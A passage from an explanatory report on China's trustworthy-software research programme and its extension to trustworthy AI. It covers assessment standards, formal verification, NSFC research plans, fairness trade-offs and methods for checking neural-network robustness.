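The standard has separate principles, evidence and levels for the process and for its products. Assessors who apply the standard must use its two lists of evidence, which fill about half of its 56 pages. A worked example and the table linking the principles to CMMI are included only for information.

To see how a single record might move through the assessment, suppose two programmers check a colleague's code for calculating loan interest and find four mistakes.

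1. They record who reviewed the code, what they found and whether the author corrected it.
2. An assessor judges the record as evidence about the process. A form with four mistakes and no sign of corrections would be worth little.
3. She uses it, together with other records, to judge the principle it supports. CMMI places peer reviews under "verification", so the record would most naturally count there.
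4. She combines her judgements of the principles into a level for the process.
5. Separately, she examines evidence about the products, such as the code and its test results, and gives them their own level.

In the closing review of the NSFC programme, from early 2018, 何 and colleagues write that a model for measuring the trustworthiness of the software process had become China's first national standard for measuring software trustworthiness, but they don't give the standard's number. GB/T 37970 came out about a year and a half later. They probably meant a draft of this standard, because they also credit the programme with an index system for evidence about the "software process and artifacts", which closely matches its title, and its foreword does not mention an earlier version. If so, they reported the standard as finished before it was.

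The main objection to the approach is that a good process does not prove a good product. A team can hold every review and file every record while working from a mistaken requirement. Basing a rating on records also gives people a reason to produce them for show. The separate product assessment is a sensible answer, because a program with poor test results can get a low level however orderly its development was. The standard does not merge the process and product levels, so a strong process cannot make up for a weak product in the final result.

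It is only a partial answer, though. "Product" here covers anything that developers use or produce, including code, models and documents. When classifying indicators, the drafters also limit development to requirements, design, coding and testing. Records of how the software performs in service have no separate heading, although they would be the best test of whether the levels mean anything.

The drafters intended the standard for software developers and for outside bodies that assess or certify software. It was still in force in October 2025, but there is little sign that either group has adopted it, and no developer or certifier appears to have published an assessment based on it. *Trustworthiness requirement‐oriented software process modeling* (Zhang, Wang and Kang, 2018) shares the standard's premise that trustworthy processes produce trustworthy software, but it was published before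 the standard and so is not evidence of adoption.

### Trusted computing, Trustie and formal methods

ISCAS's best-known result in trusted computing is the discovery of a security weakness in TPM 2.0, the specification for the chip that stores a machine's digital fingerprints. 何 and colleagues report that the weakness was in the chip's interface and that its discovery led to changes in the specification. They cite a 2015 paper by Shao, Qin, Feng and colleagues, from Feng Dengguo's group at ISCAS.

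That paper analyses "enhanced authorization", a feature for setting conditions on the use of a key. An owner might require both a password and the correct fingerprints before the chip will use the key that unlocks a disk. In a formal analysis, researchers describe the chip's commands mathematically and state what must never happen, such as someone using the key without the password. They then look for a sequence of commands that would let it happen. This can expose weaknesses that ordinary testing misses, because commands that each work correctly may be unsafe in an unusual combination. 何 and colleagues do not say what changed in the specification, so the importance of the correction is hard to judge.

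ISCAS was also one of five organisations that built Trustie, the platform with six levels of evidence. It is listed second among the builders, after the National University of Defense Technology and before Peking University, Beihang University and a software company in Shandong. Wei Jun of ISCAS is the fifth of six authors of the main paper. 王, 尹 and colleagues do not divide the credit among the five organisations, so the platform as a whole cannot be credited to ISCAS alone.

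Trustie went into service at a software park in Changsha in June 2008. Its builders developed more than 60 tools for it, covering work from requirements to maintenance, and a way to assemble people, tools and intermediate results into a "production line" for a particular kind of software. Developers could also insert small probes into a program to report its condition while it ran. By June 2013 the platform held evidence from more than 600 development projects and 700 competition entries. People were clearly using it, though student competitions are a less demanding test than use in a bank or a railway.

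ISCAS was working on formal methods before the programme began. *Basic research in computer science and software engineering at SKLCS* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2008) describes the research of the State Key Laboratory of Computer Science, which is part of ISCAS. The survey appeared as the programme was starting, so it documents the expertise ISCAS brought to the programme rather than what the programme achieved.

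One of the laboratory's subjects was real-time systems, in which a correct answer that comes too late is a failure. Its researchers worked with the duration calculus, a logic for stating how long a condition may last, which Zhou Chaochen, Tony Hoare and Anders Ravn had published in 1991. A standard example is a gas burner that may leak for at most a twentieth of any period of a minute or longer:

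ℓ ≥ 60 ⇒ 20 · ∫Leak ≤ ℓ

Here ℓ is the length of the period in seconds, and ∫Leak is the total time during which gas escapes. An engineer can then try to prove that a design for the burner's controller always keeps to the limit.

The laboratory also worked on model checking, in which a program searches all the states that a model of a system can reach for any that break a rule. The number of states grows very quickly with the size of the system, and 30 on-off switches are enough to produce more than a billion. One of the laboratory's results was a method of dividing up the search so that it needs less memory at any one time. Techniques like this give stronger grounds for relying on software than a review record does, because they examine the system's behaviour rather than its developers' habits. But the proof holds for the real program only as far as the model matches it.

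## How was trustworthiness carried over from software to AI?

In 2018, He Jifeng and other leaders of the software programme proposed extending its work to AI, and NSFC now funds research close to what they asked for. ISCAS's clearest link to trustworthy AI (可信人工智能) is a national working group on the subject, which one of its researchers headed when it began in 2020. But the properties that Chinese policy papers list under the term come mainly from international documents, and the documented influence of the software programme is small.

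### Origins of the term

Some Chinese accounts credit He Jifeng with introducing the term "trustworthy AI" in China at a Xiangshan science conference in 2017, before the G20, the group of large economies, adopted its AI principles in June 2019. In the closing review, submitted in February 2018, He Jifeng and colleagues propose opening a new field where trustworthy software meets AI, but they call its subject "the trustworthiness of intelligent software" (智能化软件可信), not "trustworthy AI". The review shows that he was promoting the idea by early 2018, but not who first used the term.

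Chinese officials at first preferred the word "responsible" to "trustworthy". *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) reports that the national committee on AI governance published principles for "responsible" AI in 2019. The committee's *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021) then included "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信) among six basic requirements. Fairness and privacy were separate requirements, so "trustworthy" had a fairly narrow meaning there.

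The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published two months earlier, gave trustworthiness a wider meaning that included privacy and fairness. It was produced by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, and JD Explore Academy, a research lab of the online retailer JD. It lists five characteristics of trustworthy AI: it is reliable and controllable, transparent and explainable, protective of data, clear about who is responsible, and inclusive of different people.

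These five items come mostly from foreign sources. Matt Sheehan, in MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021), found that they match a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and are close to the OECD's definition. A close match does not prove borrowing, since lists of good properties tend to overlap, as the Chinese and German lists for software did. But CAICT and JD knew the foreign work well. They devoted a section to it and cited the G20, the European Union and the United States in their preface. Clear responsibility and inclusiveness also have no counterpart among the six software properties that Chen and colleagues listed in 2003.

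The political backing came from within China. CAICT and JD begin with an October 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping called for AI to be secure, reliable and controllable. Their preface does not mention He Jifeng or the software programme. Most likely, Chinese leaders wanted AI under control for their own reasons, and policy writers then took much of the detail from abroad. Two years later, Cheng and Peng (2023), in *Research on the Construction of Trusted AI Standards System*, still advised China to build its standards for trustworthy AI on foreign experience.

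As well as publishing principles, CAICT began a programme of trustworthy AI evaluations in April 2021 and invited Chinese companies to submit products for testing. Sheehan expected the first tests to be crude, because there was no agreed way to measure properties such as explainability. CAICT and JD also recommended techniques including federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that outsiders can learn little about any one person.

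The term has since spread to ethics committees. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other government departments issued a trial guideline on the ethical review of AI. Yao (2026), in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, describes it as a framework for trustworthy AI.

### From the 2018 proposal to NSFC's current plan

何 and colleagues proposed a ten-year programme in which researchers would work out how to measure the trustworthiness of intelligent software and how to combine formal methods with methods that learn from data. They would also design ways to build, run and assess software that connects people, machines and physical things (人机物融合). The reviewers expected factory automation and robotics to need the results.

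NSFC opened a related major research plan in 2024, titled roughly "Basic research on intelligent software for the fusion of humans, machines and things" in English. The title uses the same Chinese phrase for humans, machines and things as the 2018 proposal. NSFC's *关于征集“面向人机物融合的智能化软件基础研究”重大研究计划2025年度项目指南建议的通告* (2024) lists three scientific questions: what such systems are made of, how to build and run them, and how to assure their quality. NSFC also wants to combine deduction, which works from rules, with induction, which works from examples. This is close to the reviewers' wish to combine formal methods with learning from data.

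Trustworthiness was the whole subject of the proposed programme, but in NSFC's plan it belongs to the third question. Much of the rest of the plan concerns operating systems, industrial software and open-source communities, and the stated national need is for China to develop key software itself. NSFC does not mention the earlier programme or the 2018 proposal in its 2024 notice or its call for 2026. The plan probably took up part of what He and his colleagues had asked for, but these documents do not identify it as the official successor.

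A separate NSFC plan, on explainable and generalisable AI, covers another part of their agenda. NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026) lists poor robustness (the ability to keep working when inputs or surroundings change), poor explainability and heavy dependence on data as basic problems of deep learning, the method behind most current AI. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) included combining logic with deep learning to make AI more reliable as a topic for key support grants. NSFC does not present this plan as work on trustworthiness, so a count of only those projects with 可信 in their titles would leave it out.

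The plan on intelligent software has also changed since it began. In December 2024, NSFC described the trustworthiness problem in terms of software that is large, fast-changing, varied and widely distributed, and that has to meet several goals at once. Most of that description would have fitted internet software in 2007. In NSFC's guidelines for 2026 projects (*关于发布面向人机物融合的智能化软件基础研究重大研究计划2026年度项目指南的通告*), the aim is a theory of software trustworthiness centred on mastering non-determinism (驾驭非确定性).

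A system is non-deterministic if the same input can lead to different results. A language model, for example, usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same question can get different answers. NSFC wants researchers to combine "logical certainty" with "probabilistic approximation", and one of its research topics is programming languages that isolate the non-deterministic parts of a program.

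Suppose a shop uses a language model to handle refunds. The model may approve one complaint and reject an identical one. A few lines of ordinary code can still block any refund larger than the price paid, whatever the model produces, and developers can verify those lines with established methods. Isolating the model in this way limits the damage from a bad decision, but it doesn't make the model more likely to decide correctly whether a customer deserves a refund, which is the decision the shop wanted it for.

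Two of the 13 topics for key support grants in 2026 respond to problems of trustworthiness. For the first, researchers are to design a way of programming that mixes natural language, ordinary code and formal constraints, to make language models and the code they generate more trustworthy. The second covers formal verification of software that combines neural networks with written rules, and tools to monitor that software as it runs. NSFC planned about 12 grants across the 13 topics, so perhaps two would deal directly with trustworthiness.

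### Why a trained model is harder to assess

A trained model has no full specification to verify it against, because developers use training for tasks that they can't describe completely. Wu, Huang and Gong mention a fatal crash in China in which a Tesla's driving system failed to recognise a road sweeper. Nobody can describe how every road sweeper looks from every angle and in every light, so developers train the system on examples instead. The examples define the right answer only for the images they include, and the right answer for a new image remains an unwritten expectation. Unwritten expectations were already the weak point of the programme's definition of trustworthy software.

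Faults are also harder to locate in a neural network. After the Ariane 5 accident, investigators identified the conversion that had failed. A neural network's output depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, and an error usually doesn't come from any single one.

Developers therefore measure a model's behaviour statistically, and an average can hide a serious weakness. If 100 of 10,000 test images show foggy roads, a model that gets every foggy image wrong and all the others right is 99% accurate. A car maker that looked only at this figure might release a system that is useless in fog. The figure also holds only for conditions like those in the test, and road conditions change.

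金, 陈 and colleagues (2026), in *工程系统深度神经网络鲁棒性*, describe a "robustness gap" (鲁棒性鸿沟) between fragile neural networks and the extreme robustness that engineering systems need. They consider this gap one of the main obstacles to using AI in such systems, and they look at remedies for factories, power grids and self-driving cars. Their article appeared in NSFC's journal, where He Jifeng and his colleagues had published the closing review eight years earlier.

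The list of attributes has grown as well. In *Quality Attributes and Practices of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), Li, Liu and colleagues at Nanjing University examined 34 earlier reviews published up to March 2022. They found 21 attributes, four of which are parts of broader ones. The table shows how many of the reviews discussed each of the broader attributes.

| Attribute | Reviews |
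|---|---|
| Privacy | 17 |
| Security | 13 |
| Explainability, including transparency | 10 |
| Fairness | 6 |
| Reliability | 3 |
| Robustness | 3 |
| Accountability | 3 |
| Human control and oversight | 2 |
| Reproducibility | 2 |
| Accuracy | 1 |
| Stability | 1 |
| Six ordinary software qualities, such as maintainability and ease of use | 1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that research had concentrated on security and privacy. Their search may have exaggerated this, because its terms included "privacy" and "security" but not "explainability" or "maintainability". The low figure for robustness is more reliable, because they did search for that word. The review also covers only the period before ChatGPT, when few people outside research used language models.

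This list also drew on foreign sources. Li and colleagues sorted 15 of the attributes under the four principles of the European Union's ethics guidelines: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They took the other six from an international standard on software quality. They argue that an AI system is still software and that software engineers should help make it trustworthy, but only one of the 34 reviews had looked at those six ordinary software qualities.

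Explainability was hardly an issue for older software, because a programmer could read the code to find out why it had produced a result. Li and colleagues say that people should be able to understand the purpose, inputs and outputs of an AI system's decision, and also how the system reached it. The second requirement matters more for verification, because if nobody wrote down the rules that a model follows, an assessor needs some way to find out which rules it has learned.

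Fairness became an attribute of trustworthy AI because models learn from records of past decisions, including unfair ones. Li and colleagues cite a system in American courts that predicted whether offenders would commit further crimes and was biased against Black people. They define a fair system as one that treats individuals and groups equally, whatever their race, religion or sex, though treating individuals equally can conflict with treating groups equally.

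Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those 90 people. It treats everyone who would repay alike, but it approves 60% of one group and 30% of the other. To make the rates equal, the bank would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who would not. More accurate predictions can't remove this conflict, so somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters more. Researchers faced a similar choice when they combined software attributes into a single score, but they were weighing different properties rather than two versions of the same one.

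### Standards and the part of ISCAS

The AI subcommittee (TC28/SC42) of China's national committee for information technology standards set up a working group on trustworthiness at its first plenary meeting, on 6 August 2020. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, Xue Yunzhi of ISCAS led the group, and its three deputy leaders came from the companies Intellifusion, SenseTime and Hisense. This is the best evidence that ISCAS had a direct role in carrying trustworthiness over to AI, though the group's work was not ISCAS's alone.

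The group's task was to study the elements of trustworthiness and ways to test them in hardware, datasets, algorithms and whole systems. SESEC lists three reports, seven standards and one set of product risk tests as work in progress. The planned standards were on:

- risk assessment and management
- a technical framework for trustworthy AI
- ethics and social relations
- the quality of datasets
- privacy protection in machine learning
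- the robustness of neural networks
- trustworthy computing devices

The list shows what the group planned to write, not whether it finished any of it. SESEC also credits the group with two completed specifications, one for assessing deep learning algorithms and one for testing machine learning models. These two date from 2018 and 2019, before the group existed, so its members probably brought them from earlier work.

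There is little sign that the group built on GB/T 37970, the ISCAS-led standard for software. The closest parallel to that standard is a "maturity model" for rating how well an organisation manages AI, which appears in CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025). CESI is the electronics standards institute that helped to draft GB/T 37970. One of the model's six dimensions is "security trustworthiness", and the approach resembles ISCAS's idea of judging software by how it was developed. But CESI traces the model to two earlier standards on data management and data security and does not mention GB/T 37970 as a source.

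Europeans have more influence over the international standards. In July 2025, CESI reported that they led the trustworthiness group on the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, while China led the group on computational methods. Of the committee's 81 standards, CESI counted 31 led by the EU, nine by China and eight by the United States. It also saw international attention moving from trustworthiness towards the quality of products and services. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since GB/T 37970 had treated trustworthiness as a measure of familiar software qualities.

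Robustness is an example of what such standards require an assessor to check. Wang, Ai and colleagues, in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, trace much of the concern about it to adversarial attacks, in which someone changes an image slightly so that a network misclassifies it. The international series on neural networks covers two ways of checking for this weakness. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* proposes guidance on formal methods. The part on statistical methods, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, was still a draft in 2026. Judging by their stated scope, both parts explain how to assess robustness but do not specify how robust a network must be.

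An assessor using a statistical method might make 3,000 small random changes to a picture of a stop sign. If the network gets every version right, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about one such change in 1,000 would fool it. That is useful against dirt or poor light, but an attacker will search for the rare change that works.

A formal method covers every change to an input up to a set size. In an invented example, a tiny network detects stop signs from the brightness of two pixels, x and y. It calculates a = x − y and b = x + y − 0.5, replaces either value with zero if it is negative, and then calculates the score 2a + b − 0.5. A positive score means "stop sign". For an image with x = 0.6 and y = 0.4, the score is 0.4. The assessor wants to know whether changing each pixel by up to 0.05 could alter the answer.

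1. She writes down the range of each pixel: x lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and y between 0.35 and 0.45.
2. She works out the lowest possible value of each intermediate result, which is 0.10 for a and 0.40 for b.
3. She puts these values into the final formula: 2 × 0.10 + 0.40 − 0.5 = 0.10.

The lowest possible score is still positive, which proves that no change of that size can alter the answer, even though there are infinitely many possible changes.

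If she allows changes of up to 0.08, the same calculation gives −0.08 and the proof fails, even though the network is still safe, with a true minimum of 0.08. The calculation assumes that a and b can reach their lowest values together, but the lowest a needs a bright second pixel and the lowest b needs a dark one. In a large network such errors build up from layer to layer, and more exact methods take much longer to run. An assessor may therefore be unable to tell a fragile network from a robust one that is hard to analyse.

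Fu Song, a research professor at ISCAS's State Key Laboratory of Computer Science, leads a group that develops theory and tools for provably dependable and secure systems, and he lists the security of deep learning among his interests. He taught at He Jifeng's university from 2013 to 2016, while the software programme was running. His work continues the laboratory's tradition in formal methods, but he joined the laboratory well after the programme ended.

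Even a complete proof of robustness guarantees less than the old proofs of correctness did. It shows that the network gives similar images the same label, but not that the label is right. A driving system that mistakes a road sweeper for open road is still robust if it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered version of the picture.
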